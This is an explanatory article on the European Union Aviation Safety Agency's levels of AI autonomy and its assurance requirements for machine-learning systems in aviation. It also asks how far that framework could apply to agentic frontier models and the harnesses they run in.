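# EASA's AI levels and agentic frontier systems

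## What is EASA's framework for AI, and why compare it with frontier models?

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and their equipment, approves the organisations that design, operate and maintain them, and drafts the safety rules those organisations work under. It also covers air traffic management, drones, aerodromes and pilot training. EASA set up a task force on artificial intelligence in October 2018, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023). Since then it has been working out what evidence to require before software that learned its behaviour from data is used for safety-related tasks. Its framework sorts AI systems into levels according to how a person and the system divide decisions and authority. The level and the severity of a possible failure determine how much the developer has to prove.

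The large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots and coding assistants now carry out long tasks with access to real computer systems, and regulators need some basis for deciding how strictly to treat them. The degree of autonomy is an obvious candidate. EASA did not write its scheme for these models, but it has worked that idea out at length in its 283-page main guidance paper.

### Why ordinary software assurance does not fit a learned model

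Aviation engineers normally justify software by tracing its code to requirements. They write down what the system must do, break that into more detailed requirements, write code to meet each one and test the code against it. An auditor can then ask which requirement a given line of code serves.

In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, explain why a neural network breaks this chain. A network's behaviour comes from numerical weights adjusted during training, and nobody can trace a particular weight to a particular requirement. Code coverage also stops being a useful measure of testing. With conventional software, testers measure how much of the code their tests have exercised, and an untested branch is a warning. In a neural network, every input exercises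 all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can produce 100% coverage while giving the tester almost no information. Developers also train the model on powerful machines and then move it to a small onboard computer, which can introduce subtle differences in behaviour.

A trained network still responds consistently to similar inputs, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. But its logic consists of correlations in the training data, and its steps don't trace back to human-written requirements, so the regulator needs another kind of evidence.

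### EASA's terms, applied to a runway camera

Suppose a camera in an aircraft's nose films the approach, a neural network finds the runway in the image, and a cockpit display shows the pilot where it is. EASA worked on a real system of this kind, for visual landing guidance, with the Swiss company Daedalean. *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* (Dubois) shows the company's landing guidance under test in the cockpit of an Eclipse jet. The details below are illustrative, but the terms come from Concept Paper Issue 02, the guidance EASA published in March 2024.

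EASA assigns each AI-based system an **assurance level**, which sets how much rigour it requires based on how bad a failure could be. Aircraft use development assurance levels, where A is the strictest, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, and D is the lowest that carries any objectives. If the pilot can see the ground and uses the camera only as a cross-check, a misplaced runway outline may do little harm. If an autopilot follows the outline down to touchdown, the same error could destroy the aircraft, so this use needs a stricter level even though the network is the same. For now, EASA will not accept components trained by supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) at levels A or B.

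The **concept of operations** (ConOps) is the document in which the developer sets out who uses the system, for what, under which conditions, and how tasks are divided. For the camera, it might name the two pilots as end users, assign the system to locate the runway, and leave the decision to land to the pilots. EASA also expects it to cover degraded conditions, such as glare from a low sun.

The **operational domain** is the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as daylight, paved runways, a minimum visibility and a range of approach angles. The limits can depend on one another; for example, the distance at which the camera must find the runway could shrink as haze thickens. For the AI component itself, EASA asks for a more detailed version called the operational design domain, which guides the choice of training images and the monitoring of data in service. *When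 the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog summary, reports that EASA's 2026 draft guidance calls the two domains a "proxy" for traceability. Although the developer cannot show which rule produced an output, they can show that it arose within the declared conditions.

**Learning assurance** is EASA's term for the planned, systematic work by which a developer shows, with adequate confidence, that it has found and corrected the errors in the learning process. The trained component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise (perform adequately on data it has never processed), and be robust. The camera's developer would have to show that the training images represent the declared runways and weather, and measure performance on separate images, perhaps from airports absent from the training set. It would also check that a smudge on the lens does not make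 the runway jump sideways on the display.

Learning assurance belongs to one of the framework's four "building blocks". Another is an analysis of the system's safety, security and ethics, which EASA always requires in full. A third deals with human factors, including whether the pilot gets an explanation in time to use it. The last covers the risk that remains when the developer cannot open the "black box" enough to meet the other objectives.

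### Frontier models, agents, harnesses and deployments

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable available at the time. By itself, it takes in text, images or other data and produces output, usually text. An agent is a model running in a loop, choosing actions, calling software tools and receiving the results until it judges the task finished.

A coding agent is one example. A programmer types that a website's login page crashes for some users. The model outputs a request to search the project's files, and a program runs the search and returns the result to the model. The model then edits a file and runs the project's tests in the same way. Two tests fail, the program returns the error messages to the model, and the model produces a different edit. This loop may repeat hundreds of times before the model reports that the bug is gone.

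The harness is the program that runs the searches and commands. It supplies the model's tools, memory, permissions and stopping rules. One harness might allow edits in a single folder, require the programmer's approval before any command that deletes data, and halt the agent after two hours. A deployment is the model and its harness, together with their permissions, users, overseers and setting. For example, a model working on an isolated copy of the code while a programmer reads every change is one deployment, and the same model running overnight with the password to a company's live customer database is another.

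The runway camera has one task, and its developer can list the conditions in which it must work. A coding agent can take almost any action a person could take at a command line, and its users give it tasks its developer didn't anticipate. An operational domain for "software work" would therefore be far harder to define than one for daylight approaches.

### The documents and their legal force

EASA has spread its framework over several documents, and so far none of them is binding law.

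The Roadmap of May 2023 is a plan that places no duties on anyone. EASA calls it a living document, published for information. Concept Paper Issue 02 followed on 6 March 2024, according to Waller's slides for the agency, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. It remains the latest final version of the guidance. It covers Levels 1 and 2, in which a person either makes the decisions or oversees the system that makes them. It applies to supervised and unsupervised learning, but only if the model is "frozen" at approval and does not keep learning in service.

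EASA states that Issue 02 is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance", but the agency can write the paper's objectives into an individual certification project through a document called a Certification Review Item. By 2023 it was already applying its earlier concept papers to projects through special conditions. A company that wants approval for a runway camera today may therefore have to satisfy the objectives as terms of its own project, well before they become general rules.

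The push towards general rules comes from the EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Chapter III, Section 2 sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight. These requirements reach aviation indirectly, through Article 108. It amends the Basic Regulation, the law under which EASA works, so that aviation rules made under it must take these requirements into account. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for EASA's rulemaking task RMT.0742, divides the work into four parts: drafting a general framework, writing guidance on how to comply with it, adapting the rules of the aviation domains that Article 108 names, and then doing the same for other domains, such as aerodromes. The terms of reference make Issue 02 the basis for all four parts.

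The first result was Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft set of detailed specifications that EASA opened for comment from 10 November 2025 to 10 March 2026. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the draft covers Levels 1 and 2 and data-driven AI, meaning supervised and unsupervised machine learning. EASA left reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward), knowledge-based systems and generative AI for later. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency says its approach classifies systems by their level of authority, with safety impact as an additional criterion.

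The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, has objected to part of EASA's framework. It told Halldale that human operators must remain the sole decision-makers, and cautioned against rules that could be read as granting AI systems operational authority, "even limited", in safety-critical settings. Level 2 grants some authority, since the system may select and carry out actions while the pilot oversees it and can override it. The disagreement is therefore about whether Level 2 systems should be allowed in the cockpit yet, which evidence about one system's reliability would not settle.

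On 3 June 2026 EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper. The agency took comments until 12 August and described the draft as completing the technical scope planned in the Roadmap (EASA, 2026). The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, to symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge, and to Level 3, where the human end user may be remote or absent. It also adds a Level 0 for systems that process information in the background.

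Neither the draft guidance nor the draft rules had become final by September 2026. Ryan (2026) reported on 10 September, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that EASA had yet to respond to comments on NPA 2025-07 or issue the second proposal, which will apply the general framework to individual aviation domains. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that month, EASA (2026) still listed Issue 03 as a proposal.

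The European Parliament adopted its position on amending the AI Act on 16 June 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The text matched what the EU institutions had already agreed, so the Council's secretariat expected the Council to approve it. The amending regulation also changes the Basic Regulation. One amendment narrows the term "safety component" to AI systems intended to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, and excludes systems that solely assist users or improve performance. That could matter in aviation, because Article 108 concerns AI systems that are safety components. A runway camera sold purely as a pilot aid might fall outside the Act's high-risk requirements while remaining subject to EASA's own safety rules. Article 108 seems to have kept its basic role, since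 EASA still described it in September, after the vote, as the provision that brings the Act into aviation law.

### What the comparison can and cannot borrow

EASA chose to write general guidance before approving its first AI applications, while the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started from individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one such project, a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. The company deliberately chose a function at level D and agreed with the FAA on the evidence for that function. The American method may well produce approvals sooner, but an agreement about cruising altitudes offers little to someone regulating coding agents. EASA's criteria are easier to apply to other systems because they concern who decides, who acts and what happens if the system fails.

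The framework's portability is limited, though, because EASA approves a system for a declared job and a frontier model does not come with one. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA's Proposed Issue 03 covers large language models and leaves some room for off-the-shelf ones, under strict limits on criticality. But it restricts the guidance to AI built for specific tasks and places artificial general intelligence beyond "what can presently be certified". A language model that sorts maintenance reports could fit within those bounds, but the same model offered to the public for any purpose probably would not.

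Aviation's rules may also apply to coding agents as tools that engineers use. EASA told the Asia-Pacific authorities that assurance should match both the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the AI. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If an organisation relies on unverified output in a safety-related activity, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. By that reasoning, the requirements for an agent that drafts flight software would depend partly on how thoroughly its users verify the draft.

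Three questions follow for frontier models in general. The first is where a tool-using agent would sit on EASA's scale if its user can switch between approving every command and approving none. The second is whether autonomy belongs to the model or to the deployment. If it belongs to the deployment, a company that releases a model cannot know its level in advance, because the company does not control how customers will use it. The third is whether the levels could be a basis for proportionate duties on frontier developers. That depends on whether the harm a model could do rises with the authority people give it or mostly with its capabilities.

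## What are the AI levels, and how is a system assigned to one?

EASA assigns a system's AI level based on what the system does for its end user (the person who works with it in operation) and how much control that person keeps. The final guidance, Issue 02, has three main levels, each split in two. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems team up with one, and Level 3 systems run with little or no human involvement. The 2026 draft adds a Level 0.

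The table below gives EASA's classification from Issue 02. Its top row comes from the paper that EASA presented to Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026.

| AI level | What the system contributes to the high-level task | Authority of the end user |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Non-decisional information automation (2026 draft) | Automated acquisition and analysis of information, with no link to decision-making | No end user interacts with it directly |
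| 1A: Human augmentation | Support for acquiring or analysing information | Full |
| 1B: Human assistance | Support for decision-making | Full |
| 2A: Human-AI cooperation | Directed decisions and automatic action | Full |
| 2B: Human-AI collaboration | Supervised automatic decisions and action | Partial |
| 3A: Safeguarded advanced automation | Safeguarded automatic decisions and action | Limited, upon alerting |
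| 3B: Non-supervised advanced automation | Non-supervised automatic decisions and action | Not applicable |

The high-level task is the broadest task on which the person and the system interact, such as descending the aircraft, rather than moving a single control. Authority means the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. EASA enters "not applicable" rather than "none" at Level 3B because no end user takes part in the operation.

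### Where the levels come from

EASA built the scheme on a classic paper in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, wanted to give designers an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate, and how far. They took a four-stage model of how people process information and matched each stage with a class of function that a machine could perform:

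- acquiring information, which means sensing and registering data
- analysing information, which draws on working memory and inference
- deciding, which means selecting among alternatives
- acting, which means carrying out the choice

The runway camera acquires the image, and the neural network analyses it to find the runway. That leaves two functions, deciding whether to continue the landing and moving the controls. A designer can automate each of the four functions to a low or a high degree. The camera system automates the analysis almost completely and leaves the decision and the action to the pilot, so a reader could learn little about the pilot's job from a single figure for how automated the system is.

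Parasuraman and colleagues also stressed that automation changes the work people do, as well as replacing some of it. For example, Boeing has an experimental system that steers an airliner between gate and runway. According to EASA, the crew member who would normally steer would instead watch the system, ready to take over. EASA's scheme is meant to describe such changes in the person's role.

The table adds two distinctions to the four functions. The first comes from HARVIS, a 2019 research project, which separated automation that supports a person in performing a function (Level 1) from automation that performs the function itself (the levels above). EASA then divided the automatic functions by the kind of control the end user has over them.

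An earlier version of the table still appears in the literature, including in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace* (2024), which came out nine months after Issue 02 replaced it. The earlier version had a single Level 2, for automatic decisions and actions that a person oversees and can override. Level 3A covered automatic decisions that a person could override, and Level 3B covered those that nobody could. Issue 02 split Level 2 by authority and redefined Levels 3A and 3B, which now differ in whether an end user is present. Readers who see "Level 3B" in a research article should therefore check which definition the article uses.

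The number of levels has changed too. EASA wrote in Issue 02 that its Roadmap identifies three general levels, but in September 2026 it presented four and again attributed them to the Roadmap.

### Directed, supervised, safeguarded and non-supervised

These four terms distinguish Levels 2A to 3B, the last four rows of the table. EASA defines each term by what the end user can do.

Under directed control, the end user can actively monitor the tasks given to the system, cross-check every decision it makes and intervene in every action. EASA equates this with full authority for the end user.

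Under supervised control, the system makes some decisions and carries out some actions in "relative independence", while it and the end user maintain a shared picture of the situation. The end user has partial authority and can still monitor actively and intervene in every action, but the definition no longer includes the ability to cross-check every decision.

Under safeguarded control, a looser arrangement, the end user oversees the operation and, after an alert, can override selected decisions and actions when safety or security requires it. The user therefore has limited authority, but may regain partial or full authority depending on the concept of operations and what happens during the flight.

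With non-supervised operation, no end user is involved, and so nobody in that role can override anything.

The first three definitions depend on what the end user can do. A pilot who can check every decision but has stopped doing so would still count as directing the system. A level by itself is therefore not evidence that anyone is monitoring the system. EASA deals with attention and workload in its human-factors guidance.

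### The boundaries, with EASA's examples

According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the boundaries between levels in the 2026 draft follow three questions in order. Does a person interact directly with the system? If so, who makes the decision? How much authority has the person handed over? The last two questions also work well for Issue 02, but the first was only introduced with Level 0.

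According to the blog, Level 0 and Level 1 differ only in whether an end user deals with the system directly. The AI makes no decisions at either level.

A case study in Issue 02 shows why EASA might have wanted the extra level and why it may be hard to apply. Europe's air traffic Network Manager forecasts each flight's path and recalculates it as new data arrive, producing roughly 300 million forecasts a day. A neural network improves one input to these forecasts, the estimate of how fast an aircraft climbs or descends. EASA put this at Level 1A, reasoning that the network only makes the information more precise and that many steps separate it from any decision. No controller deals directly with the network, which would suggest Level 0 under the draft. But controllers do receive the finished forecast, so if the "system" is the whole forecasting service, Level 1A still looks right.

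Level 1A covers systems that improve the information a person receives by sorting it, combining it or predicting what comes next. A system is Level 1B once it helps the person choose a course of action.

EASA's example is a system that listens to an air traffic controller's voice, recognises a radio frequency and suggests it to the pilot, who accepts or corrects it. This could help when the audio is poor, although EASA also notes a risk that pilots will rely on it too much. Even a single suggested frequency is enough for Level 1B, because EASA treats accepting or amending it as a choice between two alternatives. The level doesn't depend on how many options there are or whether the system shows all of them.

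Developers can easily miss this distinction. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes HaGen, a tool in which a language model drafts hazard scenarios based on aviation incident reports. The paper places the tool at Level 1A because an expert reviews, classifies and accepts each scenario before it enters any document relevant to certification, and nobody delegates a decision to the model. Those facts rule out Level 2, but they would also be true at Level 1B, where a pilot reviews the suggested frequency. One could argue for Level 1A because a hazard scenario describes what might go wrong and recommends nothing, but Level 1B fits better if the expert's choice to accept or reject the scenario counts as the decision.

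The same point applies to FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system from Kairós Aeroespacial that was one of ten finalists in a competition EASA held in September 2026. Ryan reports that it helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty, and quotes the company as saying that the pilot "remains the decision-maker". That would put it in Level 1, and Level 1B seems to fit best because the system helps crews compare options.

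At **Levels 1B and 2A**, the system starts to make decisions or carry them out. EASA's example is an automatic landing. At decision height, the point in the descent where the aircraft must either continue or break off the approach, the system proceeds with the landing or goes around for another attempt. The pilot monitors throughout and can abort even if the system has decided to land.

EASA also assigns Level 2A to some systems that carry out a course of action after a person has decided on it. It gives the example of an assistant that automatically configures the aircraft for the approach before landing.

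EASA lists Boeing's taxiing system at Level 2A. The system receives spoken instructions from ground control, reads them back over the radio and plans a route. The crew checks the route on a display and activates the system, which then operates the thrust, steering and brakes. It detects obstacles with lidar, a sensor that measures distance using laser light, and stops, follows or goes around them. The crew can amend the route or take control at any time.

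**Levels 2A and 2B** both allow automatic decisions and actions. At Level 2B, the system also takes over some authority, shares an understanding of the situation with the person, and can renegotiate who does what as events unfold.

In March 2024, most of the uses that industry was proposing were at Level 1, and EASA knew of no compelling Level 2 case outside research. So a group under its Scientific Committee invented an example called Proxima, a virtual co-pilot for a large aircraft with only one human pilot. In the scenario, the aircraft loses its autopilot during descent on a flight from Paris to Frankfurt, and the pilot has to fly by hand. Proxima monitors the aircraft and the pilot's condition. Depending on what it detects, it may start a conversation, operate aircraft systems or speak to the air traffic controller. The pilot can override it but does not have to approve each step in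 advance.

**Level 2B and Level 3A.** Every Level 2 system must let the end user intervene in every decision or action. At Level 3A, the end user can override the system only when safety requires it. EASA gives the example of an operator who supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after receiving an alert. Level 3A doesn't depend on the operator following every course correction of every drone, which would hardly be possible.

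Responsibility becomes harder to assign at the boundary between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, the end user remains accountable for the operation, as is the case today. EASA wrote in Issue 02 that guidance for Level 3 would have to consider how the transfer of authority affects accountability.

Issue 02 separates **Level 3A** from **Level 3B** only by whether an end user is present in the operation, and leaves any refinement to the later guidance. EASA's 2026 draft likewise allows for an end user who is remote or absent, and proposes ways to keep such systems under human oversight.

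### Who does which task, and when

EASA uses two terms, allocation scheme and allocation pattern, to help distinguish cooperation at Level 2A from collaboration at Level 2B. The allocation scheme is all the tasks that the person or the system may take on, and the allocation pattern is the set of tasks the system has at a particular moment.

EASA explains the scheme and the pattern with the example of a system that manages an aircraft's altitude. The system's scheme might include moving the horizontal control surfaces, extending the flaps, setting the thrust and engaging the autopilot, but nothing unrelated to altitude. The pattern can change between phases of flight while the scheme stays the same. During the initial climb, the system might be assigned the flaps, ailerons, thrust, attitude and speed. In cruise, it might only monitor and manage speed.

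At both Level 2A and Level 2B the scheme is fixed. The pattern is predefined at Level 2A and dynamic at Level 2B.

In cooperation, the system helps the end user accomplish the user's own goal. It works by direction, with the developer dividing the tasks in advance and the system telling the person what it has decided or done. Because the person already knows which tasks the system holds, the two don't need a shared understanding of the situation, and EASA doesn't consider communication essential. A predefined division of tasks need not be constant, as the altitude example suggests. It could change between climb and cruise if the developer had specified the change in advance.

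In collaboration, the person and the system pursue a shared goal and work out together how to reach it. A plan made before the flight can't cover every situation, so they must be able to redistribute tasks in real time. Each needs to know what the other is doing and knows, which is why EASA calls communication "paramount" at this level. Proxima can speak and understand natural language for this purpose. EASA uses the phrase "shared situation awareness" for ease of reading, but notes that an AI system doesn't really have awareness of a situation, only a representation of it.

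The descent of an aircraft shows how tasks might be divided at Level 2B. The goal is to manage the flight profile, and the high-level task is to descend the aircraft. The system is responsible for speed, including the throttle and airbrakes, while the pilot is responsible for attitude and trim. EASA allows a task to pass from one to the other later, but they may not both hold it at the same time, so each always knows which controls are theirs.

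### How a developer assigns a level

The developer classifies the system and has to justify the result to EASA. EASA expects the developer to first identify the end users and the high-level tasks they will perform with the system, and to define where the system begins and ends. The developer then writes the concept of operations and analyses the system's functions. Objective CL-01, the requirement to classify the system, applies only after these steps.

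The developer classifies only the system that contains machine learning. Tasks that the person performs alone, or that belong to other systems without machine learning, don't count toward its level.

EASA classifies a system by its high-level task. It warns against splitting the system into small functions, because this can produce too high a level. In the runway camera example, the network decides many times a second which pixels belong to the runway, and no pilot reviews those decisions. Considered alone, that function might seem to make unsupervised decisions and so belong at Level 3B. But the pilot's role is to make decisions using the system's landing guidance, not to oversee individual pixels, and EASA lists Daedalean's version at Level 1A.

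A system is assigned the highest level that applies to anything it can do. Proxima can configure the aircraft automatically, which EASA lists at Level 2A. It can also identify and manage failures, which EASA lists at Level 2B. Proxima is therefore Level 2B, even on a flight where nothing fails. If the developer is unsure between two levels, the higher one applies.

A system's AI level is set by its highest capability and does not change during operation. EASA contrasts this with ordinary automation scales, on which a system can move up and down between phases of flight or when part of it stops working. For example, a Level 3A drone system stays at Level 3A, rather than dropping to Level 2A, when its operator takes back full authority during an emergency.

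EASA says it made this choice because the level is an input to development and gives all areas of aviation a common reference for adjusting how much evidence a developer must provide. The developer has to gather that evidence before the system enters service, and could hardly plan for a level that depended on which mode a pilot later selected.

### Where the guidance contradicts itself

Issue 02 is inconsistent about whether a Level 1 system may act. EASA writes in the overview of the levels (section B.5) that at Level 1 "all actions are implemented by the end user" and presents this as a key difference from Level 2. The guidance on the boundary between 1A and 1B also leaves the action solely to the end user. But the note directly after that guidance allows automatic action at Level 1, depending on the concept of operations, and calls this irrelevant to the classification.

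Once the pilot has accepted a radio frequency suggested by the system, the pilot may tune the radio by hand or the system may send the frequency to the aircraft's electronics automatically. EASA classifies both as Level 1B but says they will require different levels of assessment.

The note is probably the better guide, because it belongs to the detailed classification guidance, to which the overview refers the reader, and because EASA applied it in a worked example. On this reading, the level depends on who decides, so a system that carries out a person's decision can still be Level 1.

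But the assistant that configures an aircraft for the approach also acts on a person's decision, and EASA puts it at Level 2A. The two cases may differ in scale, since one system enters a single number and the other carries out a whole course of action. EASA doesn't say how much automatic action moves a system from Level 1B to Level 2A. A system that asks for approval and then does the work could therefore be either, and the rule about doubt points to 2A.

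Another inconsistency appears in the classification of Boeing's taxiing system, which reads taxi instructions back to ground control without waiting for the crew's approval. According to the case study in Issue 02, this gives the machine some authority and leaves the crew with only partial authority, which matches Level 2B. The system fits Level 2A in every other respect. The case study assigns it Level 2A, arguing that a system should have the level it "most closely aligns with" and that one or a few higher-level features should not raise that level. Under Objective CL-01, however, a system gets the highest level that applies.

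A developer could reach Level 2A without the case study's argument. The readback is a small part of taxiing, and the crew listens to it and can correct it. Under the rule against slicing, the developer might reasonably leave it out and classify taxiing as a whole. This would keep the highest-level rule intact, whereas choosing the level a system "most closely aligns" with would let a system with a few significant powers keep the level of its many modest ones. According to the case study, the applicant and the regulator are expected to discuss classification case by case, so two similar systems could end up at different levels.

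## How much does the level change what a developer must do?

EASA adjusts a developer's duties according to the system's AI level and its criticality, meaning how severe a failure could be. The AI level mainly affects what the developer must provide to the person who works with the system, such as explanations and feedback. Criticality mainly affects how rigorously the developer must show that the trained component works, and it can rule a system out altogether. A developer who persuades EASA that a system is Level 1B rather than 2A may save some work, but this won't make a dangerous function easier to approve.

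### How EASA combines the two criteria

Issue 02 has a table of 130 objectives, the individual things a developer should do. EASA marks each one in two ways.

One mark gives the lowest AI level at which the objective applies (1A, 1B, 2A or 2B). The objective also applies at every higher level the paper covers, so a developer whose system moves from 1A to 2B keeps its existing duties and gains new ones.

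The other marks show whether, at each assurance level, the developer must meet the objective and have it checked independently, must meet it without an independent check, or may choose whether to meet it. In software assurance, an independent check is usually one done by someone who did not do the work. Some areas of aviation also have security assurance levels, which adjust three objectives on information security.

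EASA calls the AI level "rather independent" of criticality and points out that a Level 1A system could be safety-critical.

The AI level and the assurance level are still connected in practice. A pilot who reviews a system's suggestions may catch a bad one, but has less time to notice a mistake when the system acts by itself. The safety assessment can take this into account, so a system with more authority may well get a stricter assurance level. But that would follow from the assessment of its particular failures, as Issue 02 does not set a minimum assurance level for each AI level.

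### What a higher AI level adds

Of the 130 entries, 21 cover the initial analysis of the system, including its safety, security and ethics. Another 63 cover AI assurance, which includes training data, training, testing and the explanations that engineers and accident investigators need. Human factors account for 44, and the last two cover extra protection against any remaining risk.

The AI level most clearly affects the human-factors group. At Level 1A, EASA expects the user's work to stay much the same, so it relies on existing rules for interface design. For large aeroplanes, these rules require a cockpit that helps prevent crew errors and lets the crew manage those that still happen.

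At Level 1B, a person uses the system's output to make a decision and needs some basis for judging it, so eight objectives deal with explanations. If a system suggests a diversion airport, for example, its explanation should help the pilot assess whether the suggestion is appropriate, perhaps by naming the source of the weather data or showing how the system weighed risk against cost. The developer also has to decide how much detail to give and when. EASA warns that a long explanation can be useless in an emergency because the pilot has no time to absorb it.

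At Level 2A, the system makes some decisions and acts on them, so the user also needs feedback on what it has decided or done. For example, EASA says a system that can lower the landing gear should tell the crew before doing so, because the lowered gear will change how the aircraft performs. EASA also plans to adapt its existing human-factors requirements to cover how the user and the system divide roles and new ways for them to interact.

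The biggest change comes at Level 2B, where the objectives start to cover what the product must be able to do. The developer should enable the system to propose alternatives and argue for them, to hand tasks over or take them on, and to detect poor decisions by the user when time is short. If an existing product lacks one of these abilities, such as a means of negotiating with a pilot, the developer has to add it, because more thorough testing won't meet the objective.

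The raw count overstates the burden, though. Of the 34 objectives in the main human-factors series, 14 apply only if the system uses speech or gestures. A Level 2B system operated through a touchscreen would avoid most of those 14.

Comparing Issue 01 of the guidance with Issue 02 gives a rough check on this account. EASA wrote Issue 01 for Level 1 systems only. It already contained 39 learning-assurance objectives, covering matters such as data quality and testing on unseen examples, but had no separate human-factors series. Issue 02 added Level 2 and, with it, the 34 human-factors objectives. The learning-assurance objectives also increased, to 54, but five of the new ones concern reused models and surrogate models (models that stand in for another model), which can occur at any AI level. The comparison is imperfect because EASA revised other parts of the guidance at the same time, but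 it suggests that most of the technical work was already required before the guidance addressed how to supervise a system with its own authority.

The AI level also affects whether existing aviation law must change to allow a system. In Issue 02, EASA expects that aircraft systems at Levels 1A, 1B and 2A can be certified without changes to the regulatory framework. Level 2B may require changes to the certification specifications, and the rules on operating procedures and aircrew would also need revision.

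In aircraft maintenance, such changes could extend to the current rule that a person must declare an aircraft airworthy and release it to service. In a superseded draft of Issue 02, EASA wrote that Level 3 maintenance systems would conflict with this principle. In effect, an aircraft would remain in service until a system found a fault. Better evidence of the system's accuracy would not resolve the conflict, because the law requires a human signature.

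Duties towards the user would stop rising at Level 3B. In Issue 02, EASA anticipates more human-factors guidance for Level 3A, where an operator has to understand an alert well enough to step in. Level 3B has no end user, so EASA sees no need for explanations during the operation. The risk is no lower, so other safeguards are needed. EASA expected its later work on Level 3 to increase the total number of objectives.

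### What criticality adds

Learning assurance is demanding even for a system that only supplies information, and the developer has to repeat much of the testing after moving the model to the aircraft's computer.

Completeness is especially hard to demonstrate. The developer's objectives include verifying that the declared operating conditions and the data sets are appropriate (DM-08) and confirming that testing of the trained model is complete (LM-16). *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes EASA's suggested approach of dividing the range of conditions into small multidimensional boxes, called hypercubes, and checking how much data falls into each.

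The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of parameters. If a developer describes the conditions with *d* parameters and divides each into *k* bands, there are *k* to the power of *d* boxes. For a runway camera, the parameters might include distance, height, sun angle, visibility and runway width. Five parameters with ten bands each would give 100,000 boxes, which a large collection of images could plausibly cover. Ten parameters would give ten billion, and a million images could cover at most one box in 10,000. Many of those combinations would never occur, but the developer would need a defensible way to identify and exclude them.

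Partly because of problems like this, EASA won't for now accept aircraft systems whose AI components need development assurance level (DAL) A or B. It lacks accepted methods for meeting several difficult objectives at the highest assurance levels, and it has little experience of such systems in operation. AI components that use supervised or unsupervised learning can go up to DAL C. Issue 02 doesn't cover reinforcement learning, models that keep learning in service or any Level 3 system, however harmless their failures might be.

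The highest assurance level that Issue 02 accepts is lower for air traffic systems. It accepts DAL C but excludes level 2 on the software scale used in air traffic management, although EASA's table places the two in the same column.

Engineers can sometimes split a critical function between independent components and develop each to a lower assurance level, because one failure alone would not cause an accident. EASA's Issue 02 does not allow such reductions for items inside an AI component. For example, a developer could not put two neural networks in the same component and argue that each needs less assurance because the other might catch its mistakes.

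An industry standard may eventually supply some of the missing methods. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) reports that ED-324/ARP6983, the first aviation standard for AI assurance, was still a draft in November 2026. The standard's first issue will cover only supervised learning with models that do not change in service.

### A dangerous display and a harmless controller

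Two hypothetical systems show how the criteria work together. The first uses an infrared camera to find the runway in mist and displays guidance before the pilot can see the ground. It doesn't recommend or control anything, so it is Level 1A. But if the guidance is wrong but convincing, the aircraft could hit the ground short of the runway.

The second adjusts the cabin temperature. It is Level 2A because it decides when to change the setting and makes the change, while the cabin crew can follow every adjustment and reverse it. Conventional equipment keeps the temperature within safe limits, so the worst likely result is that some passengers are uncomfortable.

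| | Infrared runway display | Cabin temperature controller |
|---|---|---|
| AI level | 1A | 2A |
| Likely assurance level | A or B | D |
| Analysis of safety, security and ethics | Full | Full |
| Technical assurance | Strictest, with independent checks where EASA asks for them | Lighter, with some objectives left to the developer |
| Human factors | Existing rules for cockpit displays | Explanations, feedback on automatic actions, an agreed division of tasks |
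| Position under Issue 02 | Not accepted for now | Open to approval |

The temperature controller has more authority than the display, and its developer has more human-factors duties, but it is much easier to approve because the developer can work through those duties. The display's developer could meet every Level 1A objective and still be refused, because EASA does not yet accept AI components at the display's assurance level.

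The infrared display's developer could change how pilots use it. In the draft of Issue 02, EASA describes Daedalean's landing guidance as being for general aviation, in daylight and good visibility, on hard-surface runways, where the pilot can check the guidance against the view out of the window. Both systems are Level 1A, so whether a system is acceptable here depends entirely on the consequences of an error.

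Connecting Daedalean's system to an autopilot, which the flight tests did not do, would change the AI level too. EASA's draft puts that setup at Level 2 or 3. The developer would then have to meet new human-factors requirements and probably a stricter assurance level, since an error could move the aircraft before the pilot noticed.

### Language models in the 2026 draft

A company that builds a system around a large language model usually didn't train the model and can't inspect how its supplier did. Issue 02 touches on this problem in three objectives for reused models. The developer should assess the impact of reusing the model and confirm that a bought-in model suits the requirements. The developer should also analyse any functions the system will not use and prepare to deactivate them.

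That last objective makes sense for an image classifier that recognises a thousand objects when the aircraft needs only one of them, because the developer can discard the other outputs. A general-purpose language model used to summarise maintenance reports can also write poetry, translate Finnish and produce code, and nobody has a reliable way to remove all those abilities and leave the summarising intact. The developer could filter the model's inputs and outputs, but that restricts access to the unused functions without removing them.

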